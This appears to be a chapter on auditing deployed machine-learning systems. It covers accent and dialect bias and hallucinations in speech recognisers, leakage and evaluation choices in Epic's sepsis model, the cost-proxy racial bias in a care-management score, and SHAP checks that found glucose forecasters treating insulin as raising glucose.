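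In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) ran five freely available speech recognisers on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. They compared the effect of a missing "is" or "are" with that of a shortened word ending, such as "tes" for "test". The missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more. The shortened ending mostly affected recognition of the word itself, and its effect on the overall error rate was statistically significant in only one recogniser.

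So wording matters, at least for this feature. But the comparison may underestimate the effect of pronunciation, because software labelled which endings were shortened, and it agreed with two human annotators only 64% and 41% of the time. Mislabelled examples in both categories make a real difference look smaller.

*Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) reports that additional training on selected recordings of African American English reduced one recogniser's relative disparity by 38.9%.

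### Have the gaps narrowed?

Recognisers have become much more accurate since 2020, but the gaps have not reliably closed. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine open models on recordings of Americans reading the same sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate of seven ethnic groups on every model. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a WER of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. The difference was under 6 percentage points, compared with 16 in the 2020 audit, but the rate for Black speakers was three times the rate for white speakers, compared with less than twice in 2020. The two tests are not directly comparable, because read sentences are easier to transcribe than conversation, but they show why an auditor should report both the error rates and their ratio.

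A small gap between groups can also be misleading. Whisper large-v3 had error rates of 10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen had a larger gap but a lower error rate for Black speakers.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. For each set, they compared error rates for a standard American or southern English accent with those for the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. It shrank significantly over time in only two sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases. With only 16 systems, the study could have missed a modest improvement in the others. But progress was clearly uneven. On one set, a model Meta released in 2023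 had an error rate 65 percentage points higher for its worst-served accent than the Whisper model before it.

Metzger and colleagues attribute this to how developers test their models. Developers always tested their models on mainstream American English, but only 12 of the 61 evaluations in their technical reports considered a range of accents. A new model could therefore get much worse for some speakers without its developer noticing.

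Other researchers have used synthetic voices, which let them change the accent while keeping the sentence and recording conditions the same. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) used 120 sentences generated in 24 voices that differed in gender, age and accent. In the ten open models it tested, the more the internal representations of meaning and voice overlapped, the more the measured meaning of the same sentences differed between groups of speakers. Two closed models, which could be tested only through their inputs and outputs, showed signs of the same problem.

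By contrast, *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found that two other speech models transcribed synthetic speech about equally well in every accent tested, with error rates between 5.8% and 9.1%. Synthetic accents may be easier to recognise than real ones, so this result does not rule out a gap between real speakers with different accents.

### Impaired speech and children

The largest gaps are for people with speech impairments, some of whom rely on voice control because they cannot easily use a keyboard. Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services on speakers with dysarthria, a disorder in which damage to nerves or muscles makes speech slurred or slow. The leading services had error rates of about 1% to 2% for mild dysarthria, but every service got more than half the words wrong for severe dysarthria. The severe group had only four people, whose individual average error rates ranged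 from 49% to 78%, so the group average is a poor guide to whether a service will work for a particular person.

Aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, also raises the error rate. Mei and colleagues found that six commercial services had error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia than for a comparison group. But they collected the transcripts in October 2023, and the companies have since updated their services.

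Children's voices are higher than adults' and their pronunciation is less stable. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) cites a Whisper-based system with error rates of 12% for adults and 18% for children aged three to five. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) reports markedly more errors for children than for adults, and more for children with severe autism symptoms than for those with milder ones.

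### Sentences that nobody spoke

Recognisers that generate text word by word can also add fluent sentences with no basis in the recording, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for them in Whisper's transcripts of 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia.

The researchers ran the recordings through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May, because they expected invented text to change between runs and correctly transcribed words to stay the same. They then hand-checked the recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript. When one person said "pick the bread and peanut butter", the first transcript added an instruction about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added one about dipping sticks in egg wash.

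The researchers confirmed invented text in transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a link to a website. The true rate may have been higher, because the method misses invented text that is the same in both runs.

Average WER can hide this problem. In 100 transcripts of 15 words each, one invented 15-word sentence raises the overall error rate by only one percentage point, about the same as 15 small mistakes spread across the set.

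Invented text was more common when a larger share of the recording contained no speech. Long pauses are a common symptom of aphasia, so people with the disorder are at greater risk. To test the effect of silence, Ginjala and colleagues created counterfactual inputs by inserting it into existing recordings. When they added silence equal to a quarter of the recording's length, the error rate of Whisper-small rose more than fourfold for speakers with African accents but barely changed for Canadians. The gap did not widen steadily as they added more silence.

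On unaltered recordings of Indian-accented English, Whisper large-v3 added 9.6 extra words per 100 spoken, while the smaller Whisper-medium added 1.5. Most of the extra words were repeated phrases or small grammatical words, but about 9% were invented content that changed the meaning. The five newer models built on large language models all added fewer than 3.1 words per 100.

Recordings with no speech provide a simpler test, because the correct transcript is blank and any text is an error. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) used this method and compiled a list of common invented phrases that software can search for and remove. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a result in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026)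 points out that the problem can also spread to other recognisers, because developers train them on Whisper's transcripts.

The problem is at least partly fixable. A modified version described in *CrisperWhisper* (2024) invented no harmful text on the recordings that had led to it in the original study, although it repeated phrases on ten of them.

In medicine, transcription errors can end up in a patient's record. *Decoding disparities*, a study of conversations between nurses and patients at home, found an average error rate of 59% even for the best of four speech recognisers. Error rates were highest for short utterances, often because the software assigned correctly transcribed words to the wrong speaker, so a patient's "no" could appear as the nurse's.

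AI medical scribes add another step at which text can be invented, because a language model turns the transcript of a recorded consultation into a note. The model can make something up even when the transcript is perfect. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of medical text written by language models and found invented content in 1.47%. If errors were independent, a 20-sentence note would have about a one-in-four chance of containing at least one. To find out whether an invented symptom came from the recogniser or the language model, an examiner needs the recording, the transcript and the note. If the clinic has deleted the recording, the examiner can still compare the note with the transcript, but can't check the transcript itself.

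## Hospital risk scores compared with what happened to patients

Many hospital models predict something that has not happened yet, so an examiner must wait for the outcome or check old records to see what happened to the patients. Researchers have done this for two scores widely used in the United States, one that warns of sepsis and one that helps choose patients for a programme of extra care. In both cases, the conclusion depended heavily on what the researchers counted as the true outcome.

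### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Prompt antibiotics and fluids improve survival, but the early symptoms are vague.

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 to 20 minutes. The original version is a logistic regression, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues explain in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The inputs come from the patient's record and include any antibiotics. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital sets, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

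The usual measure of how well such a score separates patients is the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of sepsis cases that the alert catches against the share of other patients it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three without it score 5, 3 and 2. There are six ways to pair a patient with sepsis and a patient without it, and the patient with sepsis scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. A perfect score has an AUC of 1, and random numbers have an AUC of 0.5.

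Because each patient receives many scores, researchers usually take the highest one from before sepsis began. For patients who never develop sepsis, they take the highest score of the whole stay.

### The first independent test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared Epic's sepsis risk scores with patient outcomes at the University of Michigan's hospital, which was not involved in developing the model. The study covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83.

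At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model produced alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Of those patients, 843 had sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false. The model missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, or 67% of all sepsis cases. Staff had treated most of the 843 promptly without needing a warning. The other 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so about one in 38 patients who triggered an alert might have benefited from it.

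Epic replied that Michigan had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's argument that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases. It could not have improved the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

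Different ways of identifying sepsis better explain the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic used billing codes, which hospitals assign to obtain payment. The Michigan researchers looked in the records for signs of infection and organ failure and used the time when those signs appeared. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers acknowledged that Epic's analysis was not wrong but called its definition of sepsis imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

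The model was also less accurate at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, the university reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses complained that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

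### Predictions that come too late

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 9:00 and orders antibiotics and a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. The orders enter the patient's record, and at 9:15 the score rises. At 10:00 the patient's blood pressure falls and he meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A standard evaluation would count the 9:15 score as a correct prediction made 45 minutes in advance, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

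Kamran and colleagues tested how much of the model's accuracy came from cases like this. In 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, including 3,766 with sepsis, they looked for the first order that suggested a clinician suspected sepsis. This could be an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate, a blood test that helps show how ill a patient is. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the late predictions.

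| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same scores from the same patients looked good in the first calculation but no better than chance in the last. Researchers call this problem label leakage, because information that depends on the answer gets into the inputs. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, thinks some of the model's input data may reflect that clinicians already suspect sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

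The AUC of Epic's model may also have fallen because the record contains fewer test results early in a stay, which would leave any model with less data. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographic details and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So the lack of early data probably explains a good part of the decline, and the use of clinicians' orders much of the rest.

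An examiner could run this test without knowing the formula, but would need the time of every score and every order. A table of each patient's highest score and final diagnosis would not have revealed the problem.

### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan results came out, and released it in 2022. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of those before it, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data.

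The updated sepsis model is more accurate than the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had acted, the new model's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. They found no large differences in accuracy by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that went with how common sepsis was in each group.

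False alarms remain frequent. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or have many more false alarms. The model's scores are also unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and the researchers had to exclude such cases. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and the model could not have given reliable warnings for them.

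In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, according to figures Epic gave the researchers. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes the Epic model among documented cases in which responsibility for checking and correcting medical AI was unclear.

### Three definitions and two ways of counting

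No blood test or scan can determine whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying a definition to patient records, and the definitions differ. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new model against three definitions, using the same 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Staff could not see the model's scores, so the model could not influence their decisions.

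| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research; training this model | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

One definition of sepsis produced more than twice as many cases as another, although the patients and scores were the same. The AUC also depended on which patients the researchers included. In about two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and few of these patients had sepsis. They are mostly easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis, so including them raises the AUC. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75.

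Dutta and colleagues repeated the test for late predictions and concluded that the new model had largely overcome the problem. That conclusion seems slightly overstated. Under Sepsis-3, excluding scores that came after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference, but excluding those that came after the first lactate order reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

The method of counting can matter even more than the definition. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new model on 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. With each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked repeatedly throughout each stay whether the latest scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false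 alerts for every true one.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first method overstates the model's accuracy. For patients with sepsis, it used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also had shorter stays, which gave them fewer chances to trigger a false alert. The second result is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift. But it is probably worse than many hospitals would see, because Tuttle and colleagues tested the standard version without retraining it on local patients. With retrained versions and similar time limits, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84, and Wong, Currey and colleagues found 0.81 to 0.85 at three sites and 0.75 at the fourth.

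Even a warning before the official onset of sepsis may come later than clinicians would start treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and chose to start antibiotics, on average, seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the typical successful alert came two hours before onset.

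When researchers apply Sepsis-3 to records, they also require that clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed therefore counts as not having sepsis, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. Conversely, when staff can see an alert, it may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that help classify the patient as having sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced.

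### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems offer patients with complicated illnesses a care-management programme, with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use risk-scoring software to rank patients by their expected needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these scores at a large academic hospital. The study used the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

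The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same scores.

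The software did not use race as an input. It had this effect because its developers had trained it to predict each patient's costs for the following year, assuming that sicker patients cost more. They do on average, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues cite possible causes, including obstacles such as transport, work and childcare, as well as distrust and discrimination in the health system. Lack of insurance was not the cause, because all the patients were insured.

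### Calibration by group

The researchers tested the score for calibration by group, the property that the developer of COMPAS claimed for its reoffending scores. People with the same score should have the same average outcome in each group. For outcome Y, score R, and Black (B) and white (W) patients, the condition is:

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

E means the average, and the symbols after the bar show which patients are averaged. Unlike calibration, the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every patient's predicted cost were accurate, doubling them all would make the predictions wrong but leave the AUC unchanged.

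The result of the test depends on which outcome Y stands for. Suppose that each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year in group A but only $1,500 in group B, and that a model predicts everyone's costs perfectly.

| Predicted cost | Actual cost, group A | Actual cost, group B | Conditions, group A | Conditions, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | 1.5 | 2 |
| $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | 3 | 4 |
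| $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 6 | 8 |

The score is perfectly calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of $6,000 or more, someone in group A needs three medical conditions to qualify and someone in group B needs four. More data or a better algorithm would not fix this, because the score already predicts cost perfectly.

The results for the real score were similar. Among patients with the median score, average costs the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who used cost as the reference standard would have found almost no bias.

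The software automatically selected too few Black patients given how much sicker they were than white patients, but only the medical records showed this. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 18% of those automatically selected, and their average score was at the 52nd percentile, compared with the 50th for white patients. An auditor who had only the scores might therefore have concluded that the software favoured Black patients.

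An outsider who compared the scores with both costs and illnesses would have had a strong hint about the cause of the disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues could confirm the cause because they also knew what the developers had trained the model to predict. They write that without this information, researchers can only guess at how such a disparity arises.

### Changing the target

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers first simulated selecting patients using the illnesses they went on to have. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until those two groups were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could match this exactly, because those later illnesses are not known when patients are selected.

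A second experiment gives a more realistic figure. The researchers trained new models on two-thirds of the data, again without race, and tested them on the rest. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the models predicted total cost, and 26.7% when they predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the first model and 12.1% under the second. A health system that wanted only to find its most expensive patients would have a reason to keep the cost target. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the developers' choice was partly reasonable, since the programme was meant to save money. But they note that such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and increase some other kinds of spending. The right target depends on the programme's purpose, which an auditor cannot work out from the data.

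Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random among those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared only Black and white patients. Runquist (2026) reports in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* that there is still less research on other groups. A similar audit of those groups would need enough patients from each group at the same score, and a measure of illness that does not depend on how often patients see a doctor. Even the Obermeyer study identified chronic conditions from diagnoses in medical records, so if Black patients had more undiagnosed illness than white patients, the true gap was larger than the measured gap.

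## Glucose forecasts that got the effect of insulin backwards

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's cells, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. Some software that helps them choose a dose uses a model to forecast their glucose. In several studies, such models forecast glucose fairly accurately but had learned that insulin raises it rather than lowering it. Researchers have found this error by using feature attribution and by changing the insulin input and seeing how the forecast responded.

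### From a glucose reading to a dose

A continuous glucose monitor is a sensor that estimates blood glucose from the fluid between cells, usually every five minutes. The target range is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Glucose above this range damages organs over years, while glucose below it can quickly cause confusion, seizures or coma.

A forecasting model uses recent glucose readings, often with records of insulin and carbohydrate, to estimate glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The forecast may trigger a warning or feed a dose adviser, which runs the model with several possible doses and suggests the one with the best forecast. In an automated system, a control algorithm sends instructions straight to an insulin pump. The pump delivers a slow background supply, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, for meals or to correct high glucose. Stopping the pump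 does not remove insulin already in the body, so a person who has had too much needs sugar.

A good forecast of glucose is enough for a warning, but a dose adviser must also predict what would happen if the person took two more units of insulin, and a model that forecasts well can still be bad at that.

### Why insulin and carbohydrate records rise together

People usually take insulin when they eat, in proportion to the carbohydrate in the meal. The food raises their glucose before the insulin lowers it. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, note that the fall caused by a mealtime dose appears only after 60 to 120 minutes. In the records, glucose therefore typically rises after a large dose.

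Automated pumps strengthen the link between insulin and high glucose by delivering more insulin when glucose is already high or climbing. Unlogged meals make the problem worse, because the insulin dose is then the best remaining sign that the person ate. In a widely used dataset of 12 people, one participant logged 31 meals out of at least 141 expected.

Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, measured how misleading such records can be, using a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes that the FDA accepts for testing. When a simulated pump algorithm controlled the insulin, higher basal delivery was followed by higher glucose, with a correlation of 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the researchers changed the delivery themselves and kept everything else the same, the correlation was −0.93. A model trained only on the first kind of data learns to associate more insulin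 with higher glucose, even though insulin lowers it.

### The Shapley value

An examiner can check whether a model has learned the wrong relationship by using Shapley values, the game theory rule behind SHAP, to calculate how much the insulin record contributed to a forecast. The rule divides a game's payout among its players by giving each player the amount that player adds on joining the group, averaged over every possible joining order. For a forecast, the players are the inputs and the payout is the difference between the forecast and a baseline.

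Suppose a model forecasts 150 mg/dL when it has neither the insulin record nor the carbohydrate record, 155 with insulin alone, 170 with carbohydrate alone and 185 with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Insulin adds | Carbohydrate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin first | 155 − 150 = 5 | 185 − 155 = 30 |
| Carbohydrate first | 185 − 170 = 15 | 170 − 150 = 20 |
| Average | +10 | +25 |

The baseline and the two scores add up to the forecast: 150 + 10 + 25 = 185. Carbohydrate raises the forecast by 25 mg/dL, as expected, but insulin also raises it, by 10 mg/dL, when it should lower it.

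With n inputs, the value for input j is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

S is any group of inputs that leaves out j, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the forecast when the model has only those inputs. The sum runs over every such group. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The inputs before j can be arranged in |S|! ways, those after it in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, and all n inputs in n! ways. With two inputs, S is either empty or contains the other input, and each case has a weight of one half, as in the table.

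Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and proved that only this rule meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before in every combination.

### SHAP and LIME

The number of combinations doubles with each extra input. A forecaster that receives nine quantities at 36 points in time has 324 inputs and about 3 × 10⁹⁷ combinations, far too many to evaluate. Most models also cannot run with an input missing.

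SHAP gets around both problems by approximation. It fills in a missing input with values from other records and averages the resulting forecasts. The baseline is the average forecast when SHAP fills in every input this way. SHAP also tries only a sample of the combinations.

One version, Kernel SHAP, finds the scores by fitting a simple formula:

forecast ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂

Here z is 1 if the model receives the real input and 0 if it receives a substitute. Lundberg and Lee derived the weight each combination needs for the fitted numbers to equal the Shapley values. In the example, the formula must match the forecasts of 150 and 185 exactly, so the two scores must add up to 35. Scores of 10 and 25 then fit the other two forecasts most closely.

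LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is an older method that also fits a simple model. It makes altered copies of one input, runs the original model on each, and fits the simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to that input. The simple model describes the original model only near that input.

The main difference is that LIME's weights were chosen by rule of thumb, so its scores may not add up to the forecast. If all four forecasts in the example had equal weight, the fitted formula would still give insulin 10 and carbohydrate 25, but its base would be 147.5, making the total 182.5 instead of 185. With more inputs, the scores themselves can also differ.

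### Two networks with nearly the same error

In *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023) used SHAP to choose between two neural networks. They trained both on six weeks of glucose, insulin and carbohydrate records from one woman with type 1 diabetes and tested them on her last ten days of data.

The networks differed only in how they handled insulin doses and meals. The first received each dose or meal as a single event. The second used a fixed calculation to convert them into curves of how much insulin was still active and how much carbohydrate her body had yet to absorb. The two curves have different shapes, which makes the effects of insulin and carbohydrate easier to separate.

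| | Plain network | Network with curves |
|---|---|---|
| Error at 30 minutes (mg/dL) | 21.43 | 21.67 |
| Error at 60 minutes (mg/dL) | 33.16 | 33.45 |
| Effect of high insulin under SHAP | Mostly raises the forecast | Mostly lowers the forecast |
| Corrective doses suggested per period | 0 | 1 |
| Time in target range, using 30-minute forecasts | 60.9% | 80.7% |

The errors are root mean square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. A developer who chose by accuracy alone would have picked the plain network, which was slightly more accurate.

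The last two rows are medians from a simulated dosing test. Two hours after a meal, if glucose was above 180, a dose adviser ran the network with a list of possible doses and chose the one with the lowest cost:

cost = (forecast − 120)² + 10 × dose²

Suppose the forecast without insulin is 200, which carries a penalty of 6,400. If the network predicts that two units will lower glucose to 180, the penalty for that dose is 3,640 and the adviser suggests it. If it predicts that two units will raise glucose to 220, the penalty is 10,040 and the adviser suggests no insulin.

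The plain network never led to a suggestion. Prendin and colleagues estimated the effect of the other network's suggestions by fitting equations for glucose and insulin to eight hours of the woman's data after a meal, then recalculating her glucose with the extra doses. The median time in range rose from 60.9% to 80.7% with the 30-minute forecasts and to 79.2% with the 60-minute ones, and the median time below range was zero.

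The evidence about dosing is thin. It comes from five post-meal periods in one patient, whom the researchers chose partly because she recorded her meals unusually well. The networks were research models, not marketed products. In the simulator's equations, insulin lowers glucose, so a network that had learned the same was bound to do better. The dosing test alone could not have established that the effect was reversed, because an adviser would also have suggested nothing if insulin had no effect on its network's forecasts.

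The test also did not cover low glucose, where the fault is more dangerous, because the adviser acted only when glucose was high. Kushner and colleagues warn that a controller with a reversed model could add insulin when glucose is low. The same cost formula gives a forecast of 70 a score of 2,500. If the network predicts that two units of insulin will raise glucose to 90, the score falls to 940, so the adviser would recommend insulin to someone who needs sugar.

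### The same confusion in 18 people's records

Emerson, McConville and Guy (2023), in *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management*, looked for the problem in a combined 19 years of everyday records donated by 18 people who used home-built automated insulin systems. A neural network forecast the next reading with a lower median error than either a standard set of equations or a simpler network that the researchers had constrained to match the known effects of insulin and carbohydrate.

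SHAP scores for 1,000 stretches of data showed that the most accurate model mixed up the effects of insulin and carbohydrate. Insulin raised the forecast on balance over four hours. The biggest false rise came five minutes after a dose, which is much too soon for insulin to have any real effect but about when a meal would begin to raise glucose. Carbohydrate appeared to lower glucose 95 minutes after a meal, when the mealtime insulin would have been acting.

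The network outperformed the other models by the widest margin when glucose was low. Emerson and colleagues suspect this is because people often eat sugar to treat low glucose without recording it. A model constrained by physiology predicts that glucose will stay low, while an unconstrained one can learn that it usually rises. The same lack of constraints that let the network learn a false rule may therefore have improved its forecasts.

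The researchers tried two repairs to the training data. Adding meals that people had probably forgotten to log made the forecasts rise with carbohydrate throughout, but they still rose with insulin in the fourth hour. Removing days with unusual carbohydrate totals made the forecasts fall with insulin in all four hours, but they then also fell with carbohydrate in the last two. Neither repair removed the false rise five minutes after an insulin dose.

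### When the sign of a score misleads

SHAP scores describe how the model makes its forecast, which can differ from how insulin acts in the body. Someone who takes five units of insulin and logs no meal has probably eaten, so a higher glucose forecast is a sensible guess. The model could be useful in an alarm but dangerous in a dose adviser, because an extra corrective dose would come without a meal. Prendin and colleagues accept that SHAP cannot identify causes and that an examiner needs to know the physiology to recognise a fault.

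A score can also look wrong when the model is right. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a doctor testing a patient for diabetes after breakfast. On average, the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. A reading of 125 is therefore normal for a healthy person who has eaten 100 grams, but suggests diabetes on an empty stomach. For a given glucose reading, a good model should lower its estimate of diabetes when breakfast was large, so carbohydrate gets a negative Shapley value. A reader who took that as a causal effect would conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe's variant of the Shapley value uses a diagram of causes, which the examiner must supply, and gives breakfast no importance in this example.

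Correlated inputs can also distort SHAP scores. When SHAP replaces one input and keeps the others, it can create a 90-gram dinner with no insulin, or a large insulin dose in the middle of the night with no food. The model has seen few such cases, so its forecasts for them are unreliable, but they still count towards the score. Emerson and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected their results.

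An examiner can avoid impossible combinations by filling in missing inputs only with values that fit the remaining ones, but this can give one input credit for another's effect. Suppose a model ignores insulin and forecasts 190 after a meal and 150 otherwise. Half the records contain both a meal and insulin, and the other half contain neither, so the average forecast is 170. In a record with a meal, learning about the insulin first implies that there was a meal, which raises the expected forecast from 170 to 190. Learning about the carbohydrate afterwards adds nothing. In the other order, carbohydrate gets the 20 points and insulin gets none. Averaging the two orders gives each input +10, although insulin has no effect on the model. Independent substitution would correctly give insulin zero and carbohydrate +20.

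The choice of baseline can even reverse a sign. For a model that is a simple weighted sum, and with independent substitution, the SHAP score is:

score = weight × (input − average input)

Insulin can get a positive score even when a model correctly lowers its forecast by 10 mg/dL for each unit. If the dose is three units and the comparison records have an average dose of one unit, insulin scores −20. If the records come only from mealtimes, with an average of five units, the same dose scores +20, although the model and the forecast are the same. A positive score is therefore suspicious only when the dose is higher than the average in the comparison records, which is why Prendin and colleagues looked at the scores for high insulin values.

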